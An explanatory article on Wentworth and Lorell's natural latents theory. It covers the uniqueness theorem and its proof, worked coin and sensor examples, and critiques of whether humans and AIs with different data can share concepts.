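# Shared concepts when a human and an AI observe different data

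## What the uniqueness theorem says and what it assumes

Natural latents are a construction in probability theory for comparing the concepts of agents that model the world differently. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), developed them largely to determine when a human concept must have a counterpart inside an AI. Their central theorem concerns two agents that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. If a hidden variable in one agent's model meets two conditions, it can be calculated from the other agent's hidden variables.

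Suppose a human and an AI make identical forecasts of the readings from instruments placed around a sealed tank of gas. The human explains the readings by the temperature of the gas, and the AI explains them by several hundred unnamed numbers. A person who wants the AI to keep the gas below some temperature, or who wants to check whether the AI predicts that it will overheat, needs to know whether the temperature can be calculated from those numbers.

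*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have different internal structures, so identical predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. The paper contrasts this problem with everyday evidence that concepts do converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it, and neural networks seem to contain many representations that people can interpret. This evidence makes convergence likely in general but doesn't guarantee it for any particular concept. Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove such a guarantee.

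### Observables, latents and bits

The two agents in the paper are Alice and Bob; let Alice be the human and Bob the AI. Each has a probabilistic model with two kinds of variable. An observable is a variable whose value the model predicts and that someone can check by looking. A latent is a variable that nobody observes and that the model uses to explain the observables. Averaging over the latent λ leaves the agent's predictive distribution, the probabilities it gives to the observables x alone:

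P(x) = Σ P(λ) P(x | λ), summed over all values of λ

For example, suppose two lamps always show the same colour, red half the time and green half the time. Alice explains them by one hidden coin that sets both lamps. Bob explains them by two hidden coins, with both lamps turning red when the coins match and green when they differ. Their models have the same predictive distribution but different latents. Someone who knows Bob's two coins can work out Alice's coin, since it depends only on whether his match. Translation fails in the other direction, because two coins can match as heads or as tails, and Alice's coin doesn't determine which.

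The theory uses bits to measure how well a translation works. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to state the value of Y, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits still needed once X is known. Alice's coin has zero entropy given Bob's coins, but Bob's coins have 1 bit of entropy given Alice's. In the theorem, "translation" from X to Y means that H(Y | X) is zero or small.

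The theory also needs a distance between distributions, and uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average number of bits of evidence per observation that separates P from Q when the data come from P. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time are about 0.03 bits apart, so it takes about 34 flips of the fair coin to gather one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds that the coin is fair.

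### Mediation and redundancy

Now split what the agents observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂. They might be two regions of the tank, or the same instrument on two days. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once the bias is known, one roll doesn't help predict the next. When the equation holds only approximately, the mediation error ε_med is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would satisfy the equation exactly. This divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits of information that one part still provides about the other once the latent is known.

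Redundancy runs from the parts to the latent. Λ is a redund if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In the approximate case, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) must both be at most some small ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it.

A mediator must contain everything the two parts have in common, but it can also contain more, as Bob's two coins do when they mediate between the lamps. A redund can contain only what each part shows on its own, so even a constant, which contains no information, qualifies. A natural latent, such as Alice's single coin, satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything the two parts share and nothing else.

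Temperature is the standard physical example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. It also satisfies mediation, since once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk give almost no information about those of the other. Chaotic motion has scrambled any finer connection between them.

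### A mediator determines a redund

Let M be any mediator between X₁ and X₂, and R any redund over the same two parts. The theorem is that M determines R. With approximation errors it reads:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

The exact case can be proved without calculation. Fix a value m of the mediator M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal the redund R, so they always equal each other. A variable that is independent of an exact copy of itself can take only one value, because if it could take two, you could tell which from the copy. R therefore has a single value for each m, which makes it a function of M.

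The approximate case takes two steps. Start by dividing the uncertainty about R into what remains after seeing X₁ and what X₁ removes:

H(R | M) = H(R | M, X₁) + I(R; X₁ | M)

Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the first term is at most H(R | X₁), and redundancy caps that at ε_red. To bound the second term, add X₂ to R, which can only increase the information shared with X₁, and then split the result:

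I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most H(R | X₂), since X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about R than remains once X₂ is known, and redundancy bounds that by ε_red as well. The total bound is ε_med + 2 ε_red. The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves the theorem with entropies. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams. They draw M with an arrow to each part, attach one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂, add one redundancy error for each copy, and then remove the two parts. The two copies of R are then independent given M, which is possible only if M determines R.

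If Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B are both natural over the same two parts, each determines the other. A is a redund and B is a mediator, so B determines A, and by the same argument with the roles swapped, A determines B. The two latents therefore carry the same information under different labels. In the approximate case, each has small entropy given the other. If only A is natural and B is just a mediator, A can still be computed from B, as with the lamps, but B may not be computable from A. That is enough for Alice to find her concept in Bob's model, even if the model is full of things she has no word for.

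The theorem also has a converse. Suppose Alice's latent A mediates between X₁ and X₂, and she wants a guarantee that it can be computed from any mediator Bob might use. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₂ can't add any information about X₁ once X₁ is known. X₁ alone must therefore determine A. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine A too, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition. Hence natural latents are the only mediators with a guaranteed translation. The assumption that A mediates is necessary because, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a constant can also be computed from every mediator but is worthless as a concept.

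The uniqueness theorem does not show that a natural latent exists. In the exact case, redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given this shared value. Many pairs of variables do not meet both conditions, so they have no natural latent for the theorem to apply to.

### Two worked cases

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the bound using a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median of each batch, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med is zero. The redund is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it, and the second batch nearly does, failing only when the bias is so close to one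 half that the two medians may differ.

Summing over all possible counts of heads, they find that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough check agrees. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt when the bias lies in a range about 0.06 wide around one half, and in that range its uncertainty is close to a full bit. With ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

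That figure counts the redundancy error twice, although one of the two batches determines the median perfectly. Entering the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. A normal approximation to the number of heads reproduces the 0.058 and gives a true value, the entropy of the median given the bias, of about 0.041 bits. The simple bound is therefore about three times the true value, and the bound with separate errors is less than one and a half times it.

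The median is only a redund here, because two batches with the same median can still share a good deal of information about the coin's bias. The exact bias is only a mediator, because its full decimal expansion can't be determined from any batch of flips. Rounded to a sensible number of decimal places, the bias comes close to meeting both conditions. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post that uses a die for the same example, includes the words "to reasonable precision" for this reason. Finer rounding raises the redundancy error, and coarser rounding raises the mediation error.

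The result is much worse for a pair of noisy sensors. Each reads "hot" or "cold", half the time each, and they agree 90 percent of the time. All four combinations of readings occur, so no exact natural latent exists. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, uses two simple candidates for an approximate one as general benchmarks. The first is a constant, which has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is all the information the sensors share, 0.53 bits. The second is a copy of the first sensor, which mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about it that remains after reading the second sensor. If Alice uses the copy and Bob the constant, the bound is 0.53 + 0.47 = 1 bit. Alice's latent has only 1 bit of entropy, and Bob's constant reveals none of it, so the bound holds with equality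 but is useless here. The errors need to be small compared with the entropy of the concept, and half a bit is too large for a yes-or-no concept.

### Latents with noise of their own

Redundancy as defined above is deterministic, meaning that each part must determine the latent's value. The older, stochastic form is weaker. Each part must give the same information about the latent as both parts together, so that P(λ | x₁, x₂) = P(λ | x₁) = P(λ | x₂), but some uncertainty about the latent may remain. For example, suppose Alice's latent consists of her lamp coin and a second coin that influences nothing. Deterministic redundancy fails by a full bit because neither lamp reveals the second coin. Stochastic redundancy still holds because both lamps together give no more information about the latent than either one alone. The stochastic form also leads to a weaker conclusion. Two stochastic natural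 latents carry the same information about the observables, but each may contain noise that the other lacks. In the March 2025 version of their paper, which uses the stochastic form, Wentworth and Lorell also have to assume that the two agents' latents are independent given the observables. Alice can ensure this by redrawing her latent from its distribution given x with fresh randomness.

The stronger theorem would lose no generality if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart of similar quality. This is easy to prove in the exact case. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof on 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors growing at most ninefold. Harwood and Gillen found that the proof fails because one step, which replaces the latent with a resampled version, can increase the error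 without limit. The conjecture still looked sound, since in their numerical searches on small distributions the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

*Redux*, which Lorell published on 11 August 2026, gives a new proof that for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell obtained the proof with the help of large language models, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. Readers have since reduced the constant to 96, shown that it cannot be smaller than 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables. The size of the constant matters in practice because, at 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is hardly a guarantee for a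 yes-or-no concept. With a constant of 2, the limit would be 0.02 bits. The result concerns only the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. A counterexample in the discussion of *Redux* rules out the stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

### What Alice and Bob must agree on

So far M and R have been two variables in a single probability distribution. Alice's latent and Bob's latent belong to two different models, and it takes a further assumption to bring them together. Wentworth and Lorell call it agreement on observables:

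P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model), for all x₁ and x₂

This line requires the same variables, the same division of those variables into parts, and the same probabilities. The proof relies on each of these at a different step.

Both models must include X₁ and X₂ because the mediation error of Bob's latent, I(X₁; X₂ | M), and the redundancy errors of Alice's, H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), are defined in terms of those variables. If Bob's model has no X₁, the mediation error is undefined for his latent and the proof cannot begin. Alice and Bob may have any number of other observables and disagree about all of them. If they shared only X₁, Bob's latent would have nothing to mediate between, so he could use a constant, while Alice's redund could be the whole of X₁.

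To combine the two conditions, the proof needs Alice and Bob to divide the observables in the same way, because Bob's latent must mediate between the same parts from which Alice can read hers. For example, suppose there are four lamps. Lamps a and a′ always match in colour, lamps b and b′ always match, and the two pairs are independent. Alice groups a with b and a′ with b′. Her natural latent is the pair of colours, 2 bits, which can be read in full from either group. Bob groups a with a′ and b with b′. His two groups are already independent, so an empty latent mediates between them, and none of Alice's 2 bits can be recovered from it. The observables and their probabilities are the same for both, so the translation fails only because the groupings differ.

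Grouping matters even for an agent working alone. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from being a redund over single rolls, but it is close to being one over two batches of 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such large chunks for a different reason. The error bound they prove for many observables grows with the number of observables, so two batches of 500 rolls should give a much better bound than 1,000 single rolls. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. They assume, but do not derive, that Alice and Bob settle on the same chunks.

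The March 2025 version explains how equal probabilities allow both latents to enter one calculation. Alice's latent amounts to a rule P(a | x), which gives the probability of each latent value for each possible observation. Bob can add a variable to his own model that follows the same rule. Because he and Alice have the same P(x), the new variable has the same joint distribution with the observables in his model as in hers, so its redundancy errors are unchanged. His own latent mediates in his model by assumption. Both latents now belong to a single distribution, so the theorem applies. In the deterministic form, any further relationship between the two latents doesn't matter, because each error involves only one of them and the observables. If Bob's P(x) differs from Alice's, he can still define the new variable this way, but H(A | X₁) is now an average over his probabilities. Observations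 that Alice considers negligible may have substantial weight in that average, so the small error she computed no longer bounds it.

Readers who object to placing the private latents of two minds in one joint distribution can use another version of the derivation, described in the post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. It is almost the same, but it applies to particular values of the variables and replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

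The bound ε_med + 2 ε_red has terms for imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, but none for a difference between the two agents' predictive distributions. A reader raised this in the discussion of *Natural Latents* and explained that, with such a term, even a far more intelligent Bob would need a counterpart for Alice's concept wherever his predictions were only a little better than hers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that they have no such result for the theorem as it stands, although a variant built on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction by short programs, does tolerate small differences. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* rules out a general result of this kind for the ordinary version, with a counterexample in which the theorem fails even though the two agents' probabilities differ only slightly.

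## The case that agreement about two observed parts is enough

The theorem requires the human and the AI to agree exactly, but only about two observables. An AI with a thousand sensors that no human monitors can therefore meet the assumption, even if it disagrees with the human about everything else.

A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an introductory post on the theory, pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that tell humans little and asked what happens when one mind has learned from everything the other has, and more. The reply was that the model already allows for this, because the agents may have learned from different sources and may make different predictions about other parts of the world.

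In the post's example, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob is a neural network that has learned to make the same predictions. Suppose a researcher finds activations in the network (numbers it computes internally) that approximately mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred. Those activations must encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too. If the researcher instead finds activations that can be determined from either batch of rolls alone, then the bias determines the activations, though they may carry less information than the bias, such as only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Both tests involve only the two batches, so the researcher can ignore everything else the network has learned.

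Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. General relativity and Newtonian gravity make different predictions about some observations. But suppose that Newtonian gravity correctly predicted two parts of the world, and that general relativity's latents explain every connection between those parts. Then a physicist can use those latents to compute any Newtonian concept that is natural over the two parts.

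### Why one shared part is too few

In the discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that one shared observable might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell replied that at least two are necessary, because their diagram proof requires a copy of the redund on each side of the mediator.

Suppose Alice and Bob share one thermometer, which reads "high" on half of all days. Bob can match Alice's forecast without a latent by always giving "high" a probability of 50 percent. If they add a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, Bob has to account for the match, and whatever accounts for it must determine the reading. A reading from the same thermometer an hour later can also serve as the second part, as long as the temperature holds steady.

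The rest of the reader's suggestion was correct. When the agents share many observables, Alice's concept needs to be redundant over only two of them. A latent that makes a hundred readings independent also makes any two of them independent, so she can choose the pair with the smallest errors.

### What physics adds to the theorem

The theorem alone doesn't show how common natural latents are, and many pairs of variables have none. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) gives a reason to expect natural latents in the physical world anyway. Wentworth calls the approach "territory-first" because it begins with the physical system rather than the mind that models it.

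The main example is a gas in a sealed box. No instrument has infinite precision, so every real observer starts with some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. Each collision multiplies that uncertainty, so it grows exponentially. Eventually the initial measurements help with prediction only through the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which collisions leave unchanged. After that, the best possible forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds at a given temperature. A human, a superintelligence and an alien would all have to use it or something equivalent, because the limit on prediction comes from the gas.

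Better instruments postpone this only briefly. If each collision makes the error ten times larger, twenty extra decimal places of precision extend the forecast by about twenty collisions per molecule. A molecule of air at room pressure collides several billion times a second, so the advantage lasts a few nanoseconds.

To apply the theorem, let X₁ be the most precise measurement anyone can make of the molecules now, and X₂ the same measurement a minute later. Suppose everyone knows the number of molecules and the size of the box. Energy doesn't change, so either measurement reveals it, which gives redundancy. Chaos has destroyed every other usable connection between the two measurements, which gives mediation. Energy is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two times. Wentworth and Lorell describe a more general case using Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on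 the current one. If part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the process thoroughly scrambles the rest, the unchanged part is an approximate natural latent over the starting and ending states.

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* extends the argument beyond gases. Suppose an observer knows a random function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, and knows all but 50 of the input bits. The missing bits leave 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible inputs, and the output for each is like a separate coin flip. Very nearly half of those outputs are 1, so the 999,950 known bits provide less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the answer. Almost all functions with many inputs behave this way. If most physical quantities do too, then the few that anyone can predict will be the same for every observer. The laws of physics are not random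 functions, though, so this makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

A conserved quantity can be useless to most observers, as a commenter on that post pointed out. If a law of nature turns over a random, even number of coins in a long row at each step, whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, but only an observer who sees every coin can tell which it is. Average energy, by contrast, can be estimated from a modest sample of the gas. The argument therefore works for quantities that are both conserved and visible in many places. Quantities that can only be known by seeing every part may give an AI with better sensors extra concepts, but they don't take any away from the human.

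*The conversation*, an exchange between Wentworth and a critic, tests the argument on observers with unusual interests or senses. The critic first imagined someone who cares only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature still summarise all the useful information, because the molecule's later position is part of the gas's later state. The critic then argued that an observer with different sensory receptors might need different summaries, and Wentworth agreed.

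Wentworth argued that general intelligence makes up for the difference. An agent that doesn't know in advance what it will need to predict has an incentive to learn many abstractions and to pick up new ones when they become useful. The critic gave the example of infrared light, which people can't see but can detect by building thermal cameras. The critic found Wentworth's defence reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it, because it depends on how far different observers converge.

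The gas is also an unusually simple system. Wentworth says that natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the gas law, but reveal little about the law itself. A reader of *The Plan* raised the more basic objection that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. If so, an AI could understand the physical world very well and still have no natural use for them.

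### Reading a concept from an AI that has seen more

If a human concept does meet the conditions, the human may not need to see the relevant data at all. A reader of *Natural Latents* proposed sending an AI out to gather the data and then reading the human's concept from the AI's latent. Suppose two probes inside the sealed tank report only to the AI, and the human wants to know whether the gas is above 100 degrees. The proposal then works as follows:

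1. Before the AI reads the probes, it and the human give the same probabilities to everything the probes might show.
2. Either probe alone would answer the human's question, so the answer is a redund.
3. Some of the AI's internal numbers mediate between the probes, so by the theorem there is a function that converts those numbers into the answer.
4. The AI reads the probes and updates its internal numbers.
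5. The human applies the function to the updated numbers and learns whether the gas is above 100 degrees.

The human may not even have known the concept's value in any earlier case. A comment on *The conversation* gives the example of a tree species' genome. Long before anyone could sequence DNA, people could infer that something carried the information that made the trees alike. They had the concept without knowing its value, which an AI with a sequencing machine could have supplied.

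In the exact case, the function keeps working no matter how much the AI learns. If the internal numbers determine the answer in every situation the AI considers possible, they still do so after it rules some of those situations out. The guarantee is weaker in the approximate case, because the theorem limits only the average uncertainty over everything the AI might observe. With a limit of 0.01 bits, an observation that had a 1 percent chance of occurring could leave a full bit of uncertainty, which would make the function no better than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question.

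Wentworth and Lorell accepted the proposal but warned that the agents might no longer agree after updating. The theorem is not robust to small differences in the agents' probabilities, and they expect new data to make this a problem. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to both probes reading zero, while the human gives it 1 in 10,000. The two forecasts are only about 0.002 bits apart. Then one of the AI's other sensors picks up a signal that is 1,000 times more likely if the probes are going to read zero. The AI's probability rises to 50 percent, but the same signal would raise the human's to only 9 percent.

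*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that two agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, since the agents make different predictions. Such experiments are little help to a human who never sees the results.

The reader who made the proposal also pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. Suppose the human's question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and each of two sensors is right 95 percent of the time. Each sensor alone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Even if the AI's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit at the start. To lower that bound to 0.1 bits, each sensor would have to be right about 99.4 percent of the time. A thermometer can be that accurate about temperature, but a pair of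 cameras may not be that accurate about whether a patient is in pain.

### Finding the translation

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say in their conclusion that the agents must still do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

Once someone has found the right numbers inside the AI, the proof suggests a way to translate them. They can set the AI's model to those numbers, use it to generate a possible reading from one probe, and work out the human's answer from that reading. In the exact case, every reading the model can generate gives the same answer. Finding a set of internal numbers that mediates between the probes is harder, and the theorem provides no method for it. Generating the reading may also be difficult. Wentworth lists producing a realistic low-level state from a high-level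 summary among the theory's next bottlenecks.

One reader asked Wentworth and Lorell whether they had tried to implement an algorithm that builds the translation. The paper doesn't include one, and its only code calculates the uncertainty in the coin example. Another reader asked how the work might lead to applications in AI safety. The reply was that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused", and that the plan is to work out the core theory of agency first.

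## The case that human and machine share too little data

Critics of this defence mostly accept the theorem but doubt that it often applies. Two shared observables are enough for a concept that both reveal. But much of what an AI measures may not show up in anything people observe, and some of what people care about may not show up in the AI's data.

### Three spreadsheets

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes two agents who study the same spreadsheet, with a sample in each row and an observable in each column. A commenter objected that two agents almost never receive the same data, and proposed three spreadsheets, A, B and AB. One agent studies A and AB, and the other studies B and AB. The second agent can learn some of what there is to know about A from AB. The commenter asked how the first agent could pass on the rest, since the second has no latent to hold it and the first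 doesn't know what the second has already learned from B.

If the sheets differ only in their rows, the problem is fairly mild. Both agents observe the same variables in different samples, and with enough rows their probabilities come close together. The objection is more serious if the sheets have different columns.

In this example, the AI has sheets A and AB, the human has sheets B and AB, and each row describes one pine on a mountainside. The whitebark pine, an example from another discussion of natural latents, grows as a sprawling shrub in harsh, high places and as an upright tree in milder ones. A few other species can also grow as shrubs. Suppose half the pines are whitebarks, half belong to one other species, and half of each species are shrubs. Sheet AB has two photographs of each pine, and either photograph is enough to tell its shape. Sheet A has two DNA readings of each pine,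 and either reading is enough to tell its species.

Shape is a natural latent over the two photographs, provided they have nothing else in common, so the human can find it in the AI's model. Species is a natural latent over the two DNA readings, which the human doesn't have. Since shape and species are independent here, the human's uncertainty about the species is still 1 bit after seeing the photographs. If shape and species were weakly related, with shrubs making up 60 percent of whitebarks and 40 percent of the other species, a pine's shape would supply only 0.03 bits about its species.

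The AI could send the human a column with a 1 for every whitebark and a 0 for every other pine. The human could store the column, but it doesn't improve any forecast about the photographs, so in the human's model it means no more than a list of coin flips. To give the column a meaning, the AI would have to add observables to the human's model, for instance by sharing the DNA readings and explaining what they measure.

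Now suppose that sheet B records the scent of two crushed needles from each pine, and that the scent depends on the species. The human then already has the concept, perhaps under the name "resinous pines", but no shared column connects it to the AI's version. If both sheets list the same pines, the human can compare the AI's column with the scents. With twenty pines, the two would match by luck only about once in a million tries. An AI that knows nothing about sheet B can't tell beforehand whether its column will give the human a new concept, match one the human already has, or be noise.

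Another reader suggested resolving the problem with Aumann's theorem, which limits how far people with the same starting assumptions can knowingly disagree. The commenter answered that agents with different data may lack the language to report a latent's value, as when explaining Wentworth's post to a cat. The cat might trust the speaker completely, but it doesn't know that reading is possible. Many people would also need a long conversation to learn the concepts before they could understand the post.

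Wentworth agreed with the objection and called the result "toy/oversimplified in that way". The commenter accepted the simplified model as an explanation of why people, neural networks and even bacteria share features, but complained that it doesn't help anyone design methods for interpreting an AI or find out which important things those methods would miss. Wentworth preferred to ask when and why one agent uses a latent that another does not.

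The later version of the theorem removes part of the problem, because it requires agreement only about AB. The proposal to send an AI out for data removes a little more, since the human never has to see the values in sheet A. But the human must still have variables for the DNA readings and give them the same probabilities as the AI. Nobody in 1800 could have met that condition. People did infer that something like a genome existed, but only because sheet AB contained the evidence for it, the likeness between the trees. The objection is strongest where the shared data give the human no reason to suspect there is anything to ask about.

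For a person trying to control an AI, sheet B may matter more than sheet A. If the person wants to protect the resinous pines and the AI has neither scents nor DNA readings, the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to "resinous pines". Data in other columns would help only if some of it depended on the species.

The same commenter also doubted the theory because real agents, in the commenter's view, end up with a "fractal of latents" to cope with a complicated world, and most of these are useless for communication or alignment. The reply in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* was that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The common features of cats appear in every cat on Earth, while one cat's genome appears only in that cat's cells. The widespread latent is more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent expects to spend a lot of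 time near that particular cat.

This reply also gives some reason to expect overlap between agents with different data. Suppose two agents each sample 1,000 places at random. If a latent appears in 1 percent of places, both agents will almost certainly come across it. If it appears in one place in 100,000, the chance that both do is about 1 in 10,000. But people and AIs don't sample the world at random, and a latent can be present everywhere and still be invisible to one kind of sensor. A latent that appears in many places also isn't necessarily important. The commenter pointed out that a mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and the features that all cats share need not be the ones that matter most about them.

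### Instruments, scale and choice

Margot Stakenborg's essay *An Ontology of Representations* uses physics to support the critics' position. Stakenborg, who trained in theoretical physics, chemistry and philosophy of physics, accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the further claim that the important concepts generally are natural latents and that every sufficiently capable mind will find them.

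Stakenborg argues that every observation is a physical interaction. A thermometer takes heat from the bath it measures, and a telescope intercepts light. Each interaction happens at a particular scale of energy, so the data depend on how the observer is connected to the world. The same is true of an AI that only reads stored data, because someone used instruments to collect them. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, and microphones record the range of human hearing. A civilisation with other senses might have built other devices and collected very different data from the same world.

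The disturbance is often too small to matter. A thermometer with a heat capacity of 4 joules per degree, dipped into a litre of water 20 degrees warmer than itself, cools the water by about 0.02 degrees. In the theorem this would appear as a small redundancy error. Instruments that work in different ways can also reveal the same latent. In a furnace at equilibrium, a probe in the air and a measurement of the colour of the glow give the same temperature. Stakenborg objects that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature. But the agreement between two such different observables is a form of redundancy, which makes temperature a better candidate for a natural latent. The argument from instruments is stronger when one observer's instruments don't respond to a quantity at all, as with the DNA readings.

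The essay also draws on coarse-graining, which means dividing a system's detailed states into groups and ignoring the differences within each group. Physicists need it to define the entropy of a gas:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of detailed states compatible with what an observer knows about the gas as a whole, and k is a constant. In classical physics positions and speeds vary continuously, so W would be infinite. To get a finite number, physicists divide the range of possible states into small cells and count the cells. They choose the size of the cells, and a different size gives a different entropy. Stakenborg concludes that the large-scale variables also depend on choices the physics doesn't dictate.

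For temperature, the choice of cell size makes no difference. Three numbers give a molecule's position and three give its momentum. Halving the width of a cell in all six directions multiplies the number of cells per molecule by 2⁶ = 64. For N molecules, W grows by a factor of 64ᴺ and the entropy becomes

S′ = S + k N ln 64

Temperature depends only on how fast entropy rises with energy: 1/T = ∂S/∂E, with N and the volume held fixed. The added term doesn't contain the energy, so its derivative is zero and T stays the same.

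An observer's choice of which differences to ignore also affects the natural latent. Suppose two lamps always match in colour and in brightness, and that colour and brightness vary independently. The natural latent is the colour for an observer who records only colours, and the brightness for one who records only brightness. Once an observer chooses a coarse-graining, the probabilities of the lamps' states determine the latent, so it is the same for everyone who makes that choice. But colour gives no information about brightness, so a human who records colours and an AI that records brightness have no concept in common here, even though both concepts are objective.

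Soto reached a similar view in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), the exchange with Wentworth about an observer who cares about a single molecule. Wentworth held that observers have little choice about what to track, because their observations determine what they can distinguish and they can only discard information from there. To allow for observers with different senses, Soto considered calling an abstraction natural if it is a good summary for most observers on average. That definition would be of little use if observers' abstractions differed widely.

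Stakenborg also doubts that the theories of physics fit together as neatly as the territory-first argument suggests. Before physicists could say precisely how general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity, they had to restate Newton's theory in geometrical terms he never used. Whether the reduction succeeds also depends on which quantities they want to preserve. For Wentworth and Lorell's purposes, choosing those quantities is again choosing observables, and their theorem doesn't require the two theories to describe space and time in the same way. A bigger difficulty for them is that the ordinary theorem assumes exactly the same predictions, which successive theories rarely make. Galileo's law gives a falling stone constant acceleration, while under Newton's law gravity is about 3 parts in 100,000 weaker at a height of 100 metres than at the ground.

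### Would broader data bring agreement?

Stakenborg doesn't deny that present AI models resemble each other internally, but attributes the resemblance to their learning from human records. People photograph what interests them and write about many of the same things, so a model trained on photographs and a model trained on text both learn about cars. The resemblance may therefore reflect how people picture and describe cars, in which case it would be poor evidence about what an AI trained on other data would learn. Researchers may also overestimate the resemblance, because they tend to notice and report matching features. The best-documented matches, such as edge detectors, are close to the mathematically best way of encoding a picture, and there is less evidence about concepts such as "dog".

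A defender can reply that narrow data cause the differences and broader data should remove them. This is the idea behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that neural networks trained on different data and tasks converge on one statistical model of reality. According to Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, the hypothesis is appealing because a dense enough sample of reality should be compatible with only one internal geometry, while networks trained on small, unrepresentative samples each have their own blind spots. Mineault also calls the hypothesis controversial.

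Stakenborg gives two answers to this reply. The first is that even a collection of every existing dataset, from satellite images to protein structures, consists of what people chose to measure with instruments they designed. The second is that if theories at different scales don't join smoothly, data from more scales may produce separate models instead of a single one.

A patchwork doesn't have to prevent translation, however. If an AI learns about quarks, cells and galaxies and also predicts the two photographs of each pine, some part of its model must account for what the photographs have in common, and the theorem applies to that part even if the other parts don't fit with it. A patchwork is a problem for translation only if the part that people use is missing, as it might be from an AI trained purely on quantum simulations, one of Stakenborg's examples.

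The answer about human instruments is a good objection to claims about all possible minds. For AIs trained on human records, though, it is partly reassuring, because those records supply the shared observables that the theorem needs. Stakenborg acknowledges this practical benefit but warns that it depends on how developers train their models, which could change. The essay suggests that an AI would move beyond human concepts only if it could design experiments, collect its own data and revise its theories over long periods. The reassurance therefore weakens as AIs do more of that work.

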